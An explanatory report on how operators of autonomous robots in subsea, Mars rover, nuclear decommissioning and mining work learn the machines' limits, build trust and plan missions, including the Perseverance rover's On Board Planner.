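# What operators of autonomous robots in subsea, space, nuclear and mining work need to understand about them

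## The four settings, their robots and the people who run them

Autonomous robots are machines whose software chooses some of their actions without a person commanding each one. Companies and public agencies use them under the sea, on Mars, inside contaminated nuclear buildings and in mines, where people cannot work or could do so only at some risk. The operator is the person responsible for what the robot does, and plans its work, supervises it or controls it directly, usually from a ship, an office or a control room. The operator has to learn from cameras, maps and status messages what someone near the robot would see, hear or feel.

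How much the robot does alone depends a good deal on its link to the operator. Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and its display to the operator, or between a command and its effect. The round trip is the sum of both delays. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements directly from a distance by moving a stick, watching the picture and correcting. This is similar to driving when the round trip takes a fraction of a second. It fails with a round trip of a minute, because a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 90 metres before a correction takes effect and may already have hit the rock the operator saw on the screen. The usual solution is supervised autonomy, in which the robot acts and a person sets goals, watches and can intervene.

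### Subsea

A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) works on the end of a cable that carries power down from the surface and signals in both directions, and a pilot steers it by video (Ho, Pavlovic and colleagues, 2011, *Human Factors Issues When Operating Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*). ROVs inspect ships and ports, support offshore drilling and construction, and collect data at depths divers can't reach. The water is dark and often cloudy, currents push the vehicle off position, and the cable can snag on debris or in the ship's propeller.

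A cable lets the pilot control the vehicle in real time. *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (2023) draws on interviews with 13 expert operators, and all three who operated underwater robots preferred fibre-optic cable for this reason. Running the vehicle from shore over an optical link adds a delay of one to two seconds. The pilot can still drive at that delay, but working with the robot's arms becomes difficult. Even so, one crew got used to a variable two-second delay caused by a fault and went on replacing components.

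An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no cable. It follows a programmed route, collects data and returns. Radio and light fade quickly in seawater, so any communication during the mission has to use sound, which travels at about 1.5 kilometres per second and carries little data. The underwater operators reported acoustic delays of up to a minute. With delays that long, they could only make safety checks and send high-level commands.

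Distance explains little of that minute, since sound would cover 90 kilometres in that time. The operators attribute the delay to scheduling, because the two ends must take turns so that outgoing signals do not interfere with incoming ones. The acoustic modems also add delay, according to *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles* (2019). A small system with simple messages can be much faster. In *Wireless teleoperation of HSURF artificial fish in complex paths* (2024), researchers steered a robot fish with acoustic commands about 1.6 seconds apart. A minute is therefore at the slow end of working practice rather than fixed by physics, but an AUV operator should plan for it, or for no contact at all. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) describes another option, a surface vehicle that relays the acoustic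 signal by WiFi.

ROV pilots are typically technicians from electrical, mechanical or hydraulic trades who also maintain the vehicle. AUV teams are more mixed and include surveyors, ocean scientists and naval personnel. Most AUV work in 2017 still had a support vessel nearby, with an operator on board to make the critical decisions, according to *Autonomous Reactive Mission Scheduling and Task-Path Planning Architecture for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (2017). The energy industry's long-term vision is a fully autonomous offshore field, run and maintained from land, according to *The ORCA Hub* (Hastie, Lohan and colleagues, 2018).

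### Space

NASA's Perseverance rover landed in a crater on Mars in February 2021 and has since driven out of it, photographing terrain and drilling rock samples on the way. Loose sand and steep slopes are its main hazards, and nobody can dig it out if it gets stuck. On one slope of about 20 degrees, the wheels slipped by more than 94%, and the science team gave up on the target.

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which runs the mission. A radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel that distance, so the round trip takes 25. Even at its usual pace of about 93 metres an hour, Perseverance would travel nearly 40 metres between a hazard appearing in its cameras and a command to stop arriving from Earth.

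Engineers therefore plan each day's activities in advance and send the instructions to the rover together. Once a drive begins, the rover's onboard software scans up to 15 metres ahead and steers around obstacles without human help, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025).

By December 2025 the rover had completed more than 42 kilometres of commanded driving. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts the autonomous share at over 90%. By the paper's own breakdown, the rover covered 75% of the distance in its standard mode, where it avoids hazards by itself, and 23% in a mode where it follows the path sent from Earth regardless of what its cameras detect. The 75% figure is the better guide to how often the software was free to choose a way around hazards.

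The rover is still gaining freedom. In February 2026 it located itself by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit, a step towards drives of a kilometre or more on a single plan.

The operators are up to 60 engineers who are jointly responsible for the wheels, arm and sampling equipment. Those who plan the drives are called rover planners.

### Nuclear decommissioning

Radiation keeps people out of the buildings that most need dismantling, and a robot that gets stuck inside becomes radioactive waste. Often nobody is sure what these buildings contain, because the drawings are old or incomplete. According to *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* (2025), the uncertainty in a sealed cell can reach 300% when the preliminary plan is compared with the actual work.

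In nuclear work, robots mostly let people see and handle things from a distance. The best-known robot at Sellafield, the large site in north-west England where Britain is cleaning up after decades of nuclear work, is Spot, a four-legged machine made by the American company Boston Dynamics. It climbs stairs, scans rooms in 3D and measures radiation. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* traces its progress from a three-day trial in 2021 to a first deployment in a highly radioactive area in 2023/24. Sellafield Ltd is now moving the robots from trials into routine use.

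Other machines at the site are at an earlier stage. *RrOBO* describes a remotely controlled arm that engineers fitted in 2025 inside an active glovebox, a sealed cabinet where workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. The *LongOps Project Report* (2025) from the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) covers planning and control tools for very long arms that would reach places too deep for either machine. The intended sites include the damaged Fukushima Daiichi reactors in Japan.

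Signal delay is seldom a problem in nuclear work. *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* describes reactor-maintenance systems whose engineers had designed out any noticeable latency. A Spot operator works with a handset and a video feed. At Sellafield, the operator had always been on site until 2025, when the head of remote technology drove a Spot from a room in nearby Whitehaven. The engineering firm AtkinsRéalis (2025) helped to set up the trial. The robot stayed in a non-critical area, and much of the preparation went into cyber security.

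Nuclear work lacks the conditions that make autonomy necessary on a Mars mission, and regulations in the UK and most other countries often require the operator to have complete control of a remote vehicle or tool throughout the job. KHG, Germany's nuclear emergency service, used robots with no AI or autonomous functions, according to *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022).

Operators at Sellafield are largely engineers and equipment specialists. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a newcomer needs three days to get used to Spot's handset and movements, and up to two weeks to use it confidently. During the glovebox trial, engineers ran the arm while operators at the facility provided support and feedback.

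### Mining

Mining has by far the largest fleets. Autonomous haul trucks carry ore and waste rock around open pits. In *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) report 1,070 such trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and cite a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. Underground, more than 50 mines have introduced semi-autonomous loaders since 2006. Drill rigs, bulldozers and the long cutting machines used in coal mines are also automated to varying degrees.

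Taking people out of the cab protects them from dust, vibration and collisions and, underground, from diesel fumes. Danger remains in the many pits where driverless trucks share the roads with water carts, graders and light vehicles driven by people, and a driverless truck can slide out of its lane on a wet ramp.

Control runs over the mine's wireless network, where lost connections are a bigger worry than delay and a common cause of lost production. In February 2019 a truck at an Australian mine stopped when its connection dropped, then reversed into a parked truck after coverage returned. The company's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues are not persuaded, and think some failure in communication between the truck and the control room must have played a part.

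Mines automate trucks so that one person can look after many of them. Latency is not the reason, since a person could drive each truck from a control room, much as operators already fill loader buckets by remote control. One controller described looking after 25 trucks on average, each of which used to need its own driver. When one person supervises that many trucks over a network that sometimes drops out, each truck needs enough onboard software to keep its lane and stop by itself.

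Some of the controllers came from conventional mines, while others have little experience in the pit. Companies are increasingly moving control rooms from the mine to remote operations centres, sometimes in a city. At automated coal faces, by contrast, miners alternate between underground shifts and the surface control room, so they keep their feel for the job.

### A scale from teleoperation to full autonomy

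Six typical machines show how differently people and software divide the work.

| Machine | What the operator does | What the software does | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROV | Steers the vehicle and works its arms over a cable | Little beyond holding depth and heading | Teleoperation |
| Spot at Sellafield | Directs it by handset and video | Keeps balance and places the feet | Teleoperation, with automatic walking |
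| Underground loader | Fills the bucket by remote control, picks the next loading point | Drives to the dump, empties the bucket, drives back | Switches between teleoperation and supervised autonomy on every trip |
| Autonomous haul truck | Assigns work, maintains the digital road map, deals with faults | Drives the route and brakes for obstacles | Supervised autonomy inside a controlled zone |
| Perseverance | Plans the day and marks areas to avoid | Picks a path and measures wheel slip | Supervised autonomy, with no way to step in during a drive |
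| AUV | Programs the route, perhaps sends a few commands | Follows the route, collects data, returns | Close to full autonomy |

The bottom row needs caution because an AUV goes longest without a person but may decide very little. Ho and colleagues found that the AUVs of 2011 could not change their own programs, avoid unexpected obstacles or navigate precisely, and judged very few of them truly autonomous. Newer vehicles do more, but a vehicle that runs unattended for longer doesn't necessarily make more decisions. Engineers closely check every day's plan for Perseverance, yet it makes harder choices than a vehicle that follows a fixed line through open water, although none of the six sets its own goals.

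### Where learned software is at work

Engineers wrote most of the rules that control these machines. A learned controller is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data, or from trial and error, rather than from written rules. An example would be a program trained in simulation until it could hold an underwater vehicle steady in a current.

In these four settings, learned software usually recognises things in images and still rarely controls movement. The best-documented recent case goes a little beyond recognition. JPL used Claude, a family of AI models from Anthropic, to plan two Perseverance drives in December 2025. The AI identified boulder fields, sand ripples and other features from orbital images and slope data, then laid out a complete route, a job that human planners had done for 28 years. The rover drove 210 metres on one day and 246 on the other.

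The AI ran on Earth. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables, before sending anything to Mars. The rover's ordinary onboard software did the steering on the crater rim, using geometry to compare the position of each wheel with the height of the ground.

At nuclear sites, operators still control the robots' movements. *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* describes a test of a device that copies a person's hand motions to the Spot robot's arm so that it can wipe surfaces to check for contamination. Software that would plan safe grasps and tool movements alongside the operator was still a research topic in 2025.

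Spot's legs are a possible exception, because makers of walking robots have begun to train that layer of control by trial and error. It is hard to tell from outside whether haul trucks are also an exception. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that manufacturers give even the mines limited information about software changes. Learned controllers have also been demonstrated on other machines, but that is some way from routine service.

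### Awareness, mental models and trust

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. On a rainy afternoon, for example, a mine controller must know that the ramp is wet, understand that a truck may lose its grip there, and expect it to slide at its present speed, in time to slow it down. No instrument in the control room shows the state of the road, so the controller depends on somebody in the pit calling in. Ten of the 53 autonomous truck incidents that the Western Australian regulator summarised between 2010 and 2021 involved a loss of traction.

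A mental model is the operator's internal picture of how the robot works and what it will do. Perseverance's planners needed a good one in late 2024. The rover measures its progress by tracking features on the ground from one image to the next, but on a 75-metre stretch of very bland terrain it kept finding nothing to track, and two drives stopped with faults. For the third drive, the planners switched off the standard fault response and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They could do this because the ground there had proved firm and they knew from the design specifications that the rover can still free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress. The rover got across.

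Trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the robot, and trustworthiness is the assurance that the robot will behave as expected. Ho and colleagues describe AUV operators whose trust was commonly low because position reports came tens of seconds late or not at all, leaving them unsure whether the vehicle was doing its job. Establishing trustworthiness requires evidence about the robot itself, such as the tests on the Perseverance rover's wheel motors. Its designers planned for 20 kilometres of driving. When NASA asked for many more years of work, engineers re-tested the motors to the equivalent of 150 kilometres to support a new limit of 100 kilometres.

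People can also trust autonomous machines more than the evidence justifies. At one Australian mine, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than ten metres from an autonomous truck that was turning across its path. The truck braked to a stop, and the driver carried on without reporting the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver had come to rely on the truck to stop, though it might not have been able to on a wet road.

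## Learning what the robot can and cannot do

Misplaced trust in a robot is harder to correct when nobody can reach it. Before a first mission, the operator therefore has to learn what the robot does well, where it fails and how it behaves then.

### What expert operators ask for

*Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*, a University of Bristol study, examined what makes experienced operators willing to rely on their machines. The researchers interviewed 13 people who regularly work with remotely controlled arms: four in nuclear maintenance and decommissioning, three underwater, three in bomb disposal and three in surgery. The interviews averaged 47 minutes and covered what gave people confidence, when they would let the machine take the lead, and which display and control aids they found useful.

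The researchers sorted the answers into requirements and judged from context how strongly each person held each one. A "must have" scored 3 points, a "should have" 2, a "could have" 1 and a "will not have" −3. Each requirement's score was its total points divided by the number of people interviewed, so anyone who never raised it counted as zero. The researchers classed requirements scoring above 2 as mandatory, those from 1.5 to 2 as high priority, and those at zero or below as things to avoid.

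| Requirement or feature | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering understanding of what the system, its tools and the support team can and cannot do | 2.54 | Mandatory |
| Testing and training in software first, then on a physical mock-up, then on the real job | 1.85 | High priority |
| Several camera views, fixed and movable | 1.77 | High priority |
| Health warnings that explain the cause and effect of a fault | 1.77 | High priority |
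| Many hours on the particular system, with few faults | 1.54 | High priority |
| Touch or force feedback on systems with a delay | 0.00 | Avoid |
| Automatic tool changes | −0.08 | Avoid |
| Virtual-reality headset | −0.46 | Avoid |
| Control through a virtual model of the scene | −0.54 | Avoid |

Engineering understanding was the only mandatory requirement. One underwater operator explained that predicting how the vehicle will behave requires understanding its mechanical, electrical, electronic and communications parts together. This understanding includes quirks that no specification sheet would list. On one nuclear system, for example, operators who have just rotated a camera view can lose track of which way gravity pulls and let the arm drop when they switch the force feedback back on.

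The researchers also link this knowledge to regaining trust after a robot moves unexpectedly. An operator who can work out why it moved has some reason to think the movement can be avoided next time.

Two of the high-priority requirements concern practice. Operators wanted to start in simulation, where mistakes do little harm, and move to a mock-up and then the real site as the stakes rose. They also wanted many hours on the system they would actually use, and cared more about watching it behave as planned than about drilling particular techniques. That is a sensible way to build trust, but a robot that hardly ever fails in training gives the operator little practice with failure. The underwater operators added their own requirement that crews plan and train responses to the known ways the system can fail.

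The other two concern what the operator can see. A fixed camera gives an overview from a constant position, and a movable one shows detail. Warnings about the robot's health should give the cause as well as the problem. Knowing only that a motor is overheating helps little, but an operator who knows it is overheating because the arm is gripping too hard can loosen the grip.

The surgeons also wanted to know their system's functions and limits, but they didn't need to know the engineering behind them and relied on people who did. One said that the supplier's reputation came first, and that company experts then came to the hospital to demonstrate the system and help with faults. Another often had an engineer at hand to explain the cause of an error. All three also considered safety checks by a reputable authority essential. When a surgical robot breaks down, a technician or the supplier repairs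 it, while in the other fields the operator usually has to do it.

Newer technical aids ranked low, which surprised the researchers because engineers write about them enthusiastically. Only two people mentioned artificial intelligence that picks out features in the camera picture. But the figures don't show a general dislike of new technology. The headset's score is based on two refusals. The four nuclear operators gave 1.75 to a "ghost" display that shows an arm's movement before the arm makes it, and 1.50 to a detailed virtual model for planning and large movements through empty space. They also relied heavily on force feedback, using systems with no noticeable delay. Operators seem to accept an aid for a particular step once they have seen it work there, and the researchers recommend introducing new features this way, starting where the risk is low.

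### How well the finding holds up

The groups are so small that a requirement's score drops sharply if one person doesn't mention it. Engineering understanding scored 2.00 among the three underwater operators, just below the study's threshold for mandatory, while clear communication with the support team scored the full 3.00. Among the nuclear operators, engineering understanding tied with four other requirements, including physical stops that nobody can override. Its pooled score of 2.54 counts the surgeons' answers as musts, although they were asking for something weaker. Without the surgeons, eight of the remaining ten operators called it a must, which lowers its score to 2.4. It still ranks first, ahead of step-by-step testing and training at 2.0, but with a smaller lead.

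Operators seem to value engineering knowledge more because of their jobs than because of their training, since people who have to repair a machine need to know how it works. The researchers describe the operators outside surgery as generally trained engineers, and think the difference in background may explain why the surgeons answered differently. The operators' qualifications only partly support this. Three of the ten list an engineering qualification, and one of those three, who has a diploma in mechanical engineering, never mentioned needing such knowledge. An operator with a degree in marine science called it a must.

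Recruitment has the same effect. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA, 2024), a trade body, expects newcomers to have a suitable technical background before they take its introductory ROV course. Pilots without one seldom advance far enough to be interviewed as experts.

Subsea companies have begun to separate piloting from repair, which may change what pilots need to know. Thieme, Grøtli and colleagues (2025) found in *Study of the Advantages and Disadvantages of Shore-Based ROV Inspections and Operations* that controlling ship-launched ROVs from shore is already common practice in Norway's oil and gas industry. In April 2025, IMCA added a remote pilot grade to its *Guidance on competence assurance and assessment* (2025), and in July it published requirements for a separate introductory course (IMCA, 2025). A pilot on shore can't open up the vehicle, so they probably need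 to know less about replacing a part and more about describing a fault to the technician on the ship. Thieme and colleagues call for stronger training and say researchers still need to collect pilots' own experience of the new arrangements.

A bigger limit is that the robots in the Bristol study made almost no decisions. The nuclear operators used pre-programmed movements only to bring the arm near its target, and only after a second person had checked each movement. They took full control before touching anything. Knowing the motors and cables helps a lot in predicting what a machine will do when it follows a person's hand, but much less in explaining why an autonomous vehicle turned left. The study also records opinions, and it calls for experiments to check whether meeting the requirements makes a system more trustworthy.

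### What people expect of a vehicle that works alone

The Large Modifiable Underwater Mothership (MUM) is a planned vehicle for long autonomous missions, including some under Arctic ice, where nobody could steer it. For *Trust your MUM*, Schmitz and Braun (2025) interviewed 21 potential operators between November 2022 and March 2023, including people from marine research, ship safety and offshore energy. The interviewees could describe only their expectations because the vehicle was still in development, and Schmitz and Braun warn against generalising from the sample.

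These interviewees also thought operators need to know the vehicle thoroughly. One said that an operator should know it "by heart", including its modules, weak points and limits. Others asked for a clear emergency protocol, so that the operator knows in advance what the vehicle will do and how to respond. The interviewees also wanted to follow how the vehicle reaches a decision, which the Bristol operators had less need to do. One argued that nobody can take responsibility for a decision without understanding how the system came to it. Interviews can't establish whether explanations help people predict what a robot will do, so that has to be tested in experiments.

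The participants also wanted evidence from outside the control room. They mentioned backup propulsion and navigation systems, parts with a good record in other vehicles, and tests in many randomly chosen scenarios. Several cared about the manufacturer's reputation, and one wanted the design team on call around the clock. These answers resemble the surgeons' and seem to have a similar reason, since few of the participants would expect to repair such a vehicle themselves.

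Participants were sceptical about how the vehicle's AI would handle situations that its training hadn't covered. Many such situations arise at sea, and participants mentioned the edge of a current, which sensors can't readily measure, and interactions between ships, where skippers rely on experience and courtesy as well as rules.

Many also wanted to be able to step in at any time, including some who knew this would be impossible under ice. One participant replied that anyone who wants constant control should use an ROV, which is connected by a cable. Another insisted on an emergency stop but still felt in control when sending the vehicle out of range, because that was a deliberate choice. Schmitz and Braun conclude that people give up control more readily when they feel they chose to. That feeling may help a manufacturer win acceptance, but it doesn't make the mission safer. If nobody can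 recall the vehicle, the operator has to apply what they know about it before launch.

### When the developers cannot fully explain the controller

It is harder for operators to know a robot thoroughly when part of its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by engineers. For example, engineers can write a rule for holding an underwater vehicle steady in a current that makes the thrusters push harder the further the vehicle drifts, up to their maximum. An operator who knows this rule can work out roughly how strong a current would have to be to carry the vehicle away.

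A learned controller for the same job may contain many thousands of numbers adjusted during training. Its developers know how they trained it and can measure what it does, but they often can't explain why it set a particular thrust or predict what it would do in a current unlike any in its training. Relying on the supplier's expert, as surgeons do, also works less well, because the expert can find a blocked thruster but can't fully explain the controller to operators.

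Operators can still learn a lot about such a robot. Its developers can tell them which currents, depths and loads the training covered, what happened in tests beyond that range, and whether control got worse gradually or failed all at once. These tests establish the operating envelope, the stated range of conditions in which the robot has been shown to work. Operators can understand the rest of the vehicle through ordinary engineering, including the batteries, the sensors and any runtime monitor, which is separate software that checks the robot's behaviour against fixed limits and can stop it.

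This understanding is more limited than what the Bristol operators had in mind. It lets operators predict what the robot will do in the tested conditions but little beyond that, so an operator who sends the robot into other conditions is guessing. This knowledge also goes out of date, because a retrained controller may do worse in conditions that the old version handled well, and practice with the old version is then less useful. Mines that hear little from truck manufacturers about software changes would struggle to keep their staff's knowledge current.

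Schmitz and Braun suggest that a vehicle like MUM could report its level of confidence in its abilities and show operators which tasks they can leave to it. This would be useful if someone has checked the confidence figures against results. A learned system can report high confidence and be wrong, especially in unfamiliar conditions, so operators should ask how often the vehicle succeeded when it reported high confidence.

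### How operators learn today

The planners of NASA's earlier Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, learned largely by watching what the rovers did. *Learning To Drive The Mars Rovers* (Cooper, 2006) describes an apprenticeship that began with several months of interpreting data from the rovers. Trainees then spent five to eight months shadowing the planner who checked the commands, gradually taking on more of the work, before shadowing the planner who wrote them.

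Planners had to get to know the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity separately, because Spirit was short of power and Opportunity had developed other faults. When either rover estimated its progress from its wheels, it did not allow for slip, so planners commanded a slightly longer drive than they wanted. Cooper, the lead driver, thought apprenticeship was the only effective way to teach such things. That is one practitioner's judgement, but apprenticeship also suits robots with learned controllers, because it teaches people from a record of how the robot has behaved.

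On the International Space Station, the length of training depends on the job. Two European astronauts took an eight-day course on Canadarm2, the station's large robot arm, with theory followed by practice at replica workstations, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *ESA astronauts complete robotics training at the CSA* (2025). Ground controllers, who prepare procedures, power up the arm and deal with faults, train for far longer. Jones's *UofT grad becomes 14th Canadian to earn robotics flight controller certification* describes an engineer who had already supported the arm's flight controllers and still needed a year of training, which included courses on the station's other systems and ended with a simulated spacewalk full of faults. SpaceQ reported in August 2026 that instructors constantly update the virtual training environment to show the current positions of antennas and other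 movable equipment.

Learning to use Spot at Sellafield is quick by comparison, with three days of familiarisation and up to two weeks to confident use. Those figures cover the handset, the legs and the arm, but not how long a newcomer needs to learn where the robot is likely to fall, lose its signal or get stuck. Sellafield Ltd reports that the company that supplies and maintains the robots also helps train operators, an arrangement much like the surgeons'.

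Most Spot operators have trained on the real robots, which are few and expensive to damage. Nuclear Engineering International describes a simulator from RAICo, a British research collaboration on nuclear robotics. Trainees use a handset similar to the real one to practise climbing stairs and recovering from a fall, sometimes in an exact digital copy of the building where they will work. Sellafield has three of the simulators and Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, has two. Operators there praise them, but the article doesn't compare people trained on the simulator with people who learned on the robot itself.

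RAICo has since produced software that lets operators build their own exercises without writing code (Mitchell, 2026, *RAICo software speeds nuclear robot training setup*). Sellafield is introducing it in the simulator for one of its waste silos. A crew that encounters an awkward piece of waste could then turn it into an exercise for the next crew without waiting for a software specialist.

Subsea pilots train more formally, starting with an introductory course and moving on to a competence process with set tables. In June 2025, IMCA (2025) announced requirements for approving ROV simulators.

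*Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (Chirgwin, 2021) is based on six years of observation in seven control rooms at four Australian mining companies, and on informal interviews with more than 100 people. Controllers learned to use each system from its manufacturer and nearly everything else from colleagues, who could teach only the functions they had used or understood themselves. Experienced controllers from conventional mines often waited two or three months for the manufacturer's course, and companies were reluctant to release people for training because production would suffer.

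Mine controllers had a large job to learn. Of the 232 control-room tasks Chirgwin counted, the mine controller was responsible for 52, and no other role had more than 17. Some mine planners had no training in the autonomous system either, and sent the controllers plans that didn't suit it.

Chirgwin had worked for a truck manufacturer and later as a controller, and was employed at the control rooms in the study. This background gave Chirgwin unusual access, but also a stake in the argument that companies neglect the role. The observations are at least five years old, and by the time they ended, some companies were writing training plans and Australia had its first nationally recognised course for control-room operators. Even so, operators of autonomous machines can't learn about a rare failure from colleagues if nobody on the crew has seen it.

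### Questions to answer before a first mission

Britain is still developing national standards for remote operators of uncrewed vessels, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703*, but the competency tables in the UK government's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* are a useful model. Under these tables, an operator should know what autonomous systems can and cannot do, how the systems respond automatically to failures, and when a person has to intervene. The following questions for a new operator are based on the tables, the interviews and the training practices above.

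1. In what conditions has this robot been shown to work? The answer should contain figures, such as the steepest slope, the strongest current or the wettest road, and say who tested them.
2. How does this particular machine differ from others of its type? It may have a weak battery, a worn joint or a camera with a blind spot.
3. Which decisions will the software make during the mission, and which are the operator's?
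4. What can the sensors miss or get wrong, and how would that look on the screen?
5. What will the robot do if it loses contact, power or its position, and what will it do when contact returns? The truck that reversed into a parked vehicle in 2019 did so after its connection came back.
6. What is the safe state, meaning a condition in which the robot does no further harm? Surfacing is often right for an underwater vehicle, but it is impossible under ice and dangerous beneath a ship.
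7. Which signs call for intervention, and can a command still arrive in time to help?
8. What usually causes each of the common alarms, and what happens if the operator ignores it?
9. Which parts of the robot's behaviour come from training? For those parts, the operator should know what conditions the training covered, how the controller failed in tests and what has changed since the last version.
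10. Who can explain or repair the robot, and can the operator reach that person during the mission?
11. Which failures has the operator already handled in a simulator or on a mock-up?

An operator could learn good answers to most of these questions from a manual and still be unable to use them. A better test is to replay a recorded mission, stop it shortly before something goes wrong, and ask the operator what the robot will do next. Instructors can repeat this with different faults and in unfamiliar conditions, and compare the predictions with what the robot did. An operator who predicts well in ordinary conditions but badly near the robot's limits needs more training before operating it near those limits.

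## Planning a mission in which the robot makes some of the decisions

Plans for Mars rovers used to fix nearly everything in advance, including when the rover woke up and went to sleep. Since 5 October 2023, a program on Perseverance called the On Board Planner has scheduled the rover's activities, sleep and motor heating. People on Earth still choose the activities. The program is an older kind of AI that searches for a workable timetable using rules that engineers wrote, rather than a learned controller.

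### Fixed sequences and their margins

For more than two years after landing, Perseverance worked the same way as earlier Mars rovers. Engineers sent a master sequence, a list of commands that woke the rover, started each activity in a fixed order at a fixed time, and shut the rover down. They couldn't know exactly how long a drive would take or how cold the motors would be, so they assumed long drives and cold motors. If a drive ended early, the rover stayed awake with nothing to do until the next activity was scheduled to start.

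The rover's power source runs constantly but supplies less power than the rover uses while awake, so the battery charges only during sleep, as Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien explain in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020). Half an hour spent awake and waiting therefore drains the battery and leaves half an hour less for charging.

*In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, reports that activities on Curiosity, the rover that landed in 2012, took 28% less time than planned on average, which wasted time in the schedule. Cautious forecasts also kept work out of the plan. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) quotes a report from one Curiosity planning shift in which the forecast battery charge was too low, so the team dropped the disposal of a rock sample and shortened another instrument's observations.

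Perseverance had a bigger job than Curiosity because it also had to collect and store rock cores. JPL (2024) concluded that the rover had to get more done each Martian day, and onboard scheduling was one way to do that.

### What operators send now

Operators now send a file that can describe up to 100 activities. For each activity, they give the period in which it may start, its expected duration, its priority and the equipment it needs. They can also make one activity depend on others, so that, for example, the robot photographs a new parking place only after driving there. Limits for the whole plan include the lowest permitted battery charge and the charge that must be left for the next plan.

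The planner adds the sleep, wake-ups and heating. Motors and some instruments must be warm before use, and warming them takes longer in the cold morning than at midday, so the energy needed for an activity depends on when it starts.

The planner doesn't control when the rover communicates with Earth, and it can't invent new activities. When the planner starts a drive, it runs a command sequence that people wrote, as the master sequence did. The ordinary fault protection that guards against human mistakes stays in place underneath the planner.

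### How the planner builds and changes a schedule

The planner takes the activity with the highest priority and works out when it could start under each constraint separately. It keeps only the times that satisfy all of them:

S = W ∩ D ∩ R

Here W is the set of start times the operators allow, D the times that fit the activity's dependencies, and R the times when the necessary equipment is free for long enough. The planner also checks whether the battery can power the activity, its heating and the robot's time awake. If a suitable time remains, the planner schedules the activity and goes on to the next one in priority order. It never moves an activity it has already placed.

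Suppose two activities each need the robot arm for an hour. The more important one can start at any time from 10:00 to 13:00, and the other only from 10:00 to 10:30. The planner schedules the important one at 10:00, which occupies the arm until 11:00. The other then has no possible start time, so the planner leaves it out. A person would have scheduled the other at 10:00 and the important one at 11:00, fitting in both.

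Engineers accepted such results because the rover's computer is slow. It runs at 133 megahertz and shares its time among about 90 programs. Agrawal and colleagues estimated that the planner would run several thousand times slower than on an ordinary laptop, and trying alternative arrangements would have made it slower still. They allowed a cautious 60 seconds for each schedule, but the average in the first year of use was six seconds.

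A separate program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule and checks the rover's state about once a second. If the rover is idle and a later activity is ready, the controller starts it early. If the motors are colder than forecast, it extends the heating and delays the drive. When a delay grows too long, the controller vetoes the activity and the planner looks for another time.

Small changes don't require a new schedule. The planner makes one when an activity fails, is vetoed, or ends much earlier or later than expected. It also makes one when the rover wakes and about once an hour while it is awake, according to Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*. Because the calculation takes several seconds, the planner can't schedule a new activity to start in the next few moments, and the controller handles whatever is about to start. Perseverance revises its schedule 16 times a day on average,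 according to Chien's 2026 talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars*.

### What happens when an activity fails

Operators have to decide in advance how a failure should affect the rest of the day's activities. Parjan and Gaines describe a test with five activities, A to E, in which an engineer deliberately made A fail.

| Activity | Condition for starting | Result after A failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Failed |
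| B | None | Free to run |
| C | A has succeeded and B has finished | Dropped from the schedule |
| D | C has finished or has not been scheduled | Free to run |
| E | D has finished or has not been scheduled | Free to run |

C needed A to succeed, so the planner removed C as soon as A failed, whatever happened to B. D had a looser condition. Removing C from the schedule made "has not been scheduled" true, so D could go ahead, followed by E.

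Because of how D's condition is worded, D has to wait for C while C is still in the schedule, which keeps the activities in order. If C drops out, D no longer has to wait. If the operators had written only "C has finished", D could not have run without C. The engineers tested this arrangement because the team that drives the rover intended to use it.

An activity counts as "finished" even if it fails, so an operator who needs the drill to have worked must ask for success. Asking for "finished" is enough when the operator only needs the arm to be free.

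Less obviously, the planner can leave out an activity because its start condition refers to another activity that doesn't exist. Suppose B may start only when X has not been scheduled, and X appears in neither the current plan nor the last two. The planner treats the condition as false and leaves B out, although ordinary logic would let B run. An operator who enters the wrong reference will therefore probably lose the activity.

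### What the mission has gained

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner raised the Perseverance rover's science productivity by more than 10%. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that idle time also fell significantly.

Gaines credits the planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in its first year, including 75 metres on a single drive. Under the old method, a drive had to stop at its planned time even if the rover had energy left. Some measurements improved too. One instrument on the arm works best within a limited temperature range, and the old, cautious heating often left it too warm. The planner can start heating later on a mild day, or take the measurement earlier if the instrument is ready.

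Most of these figures come from the planner's developers and their JPL colleagues, who had no second rover working the old way for comparison. The terrain, the season and the team's experience also changed after October 2023. Still, engineers can easily trace the causes in the rover's records. For example, they can see the energy saved when an activity ends early and the rover goes to sleep.

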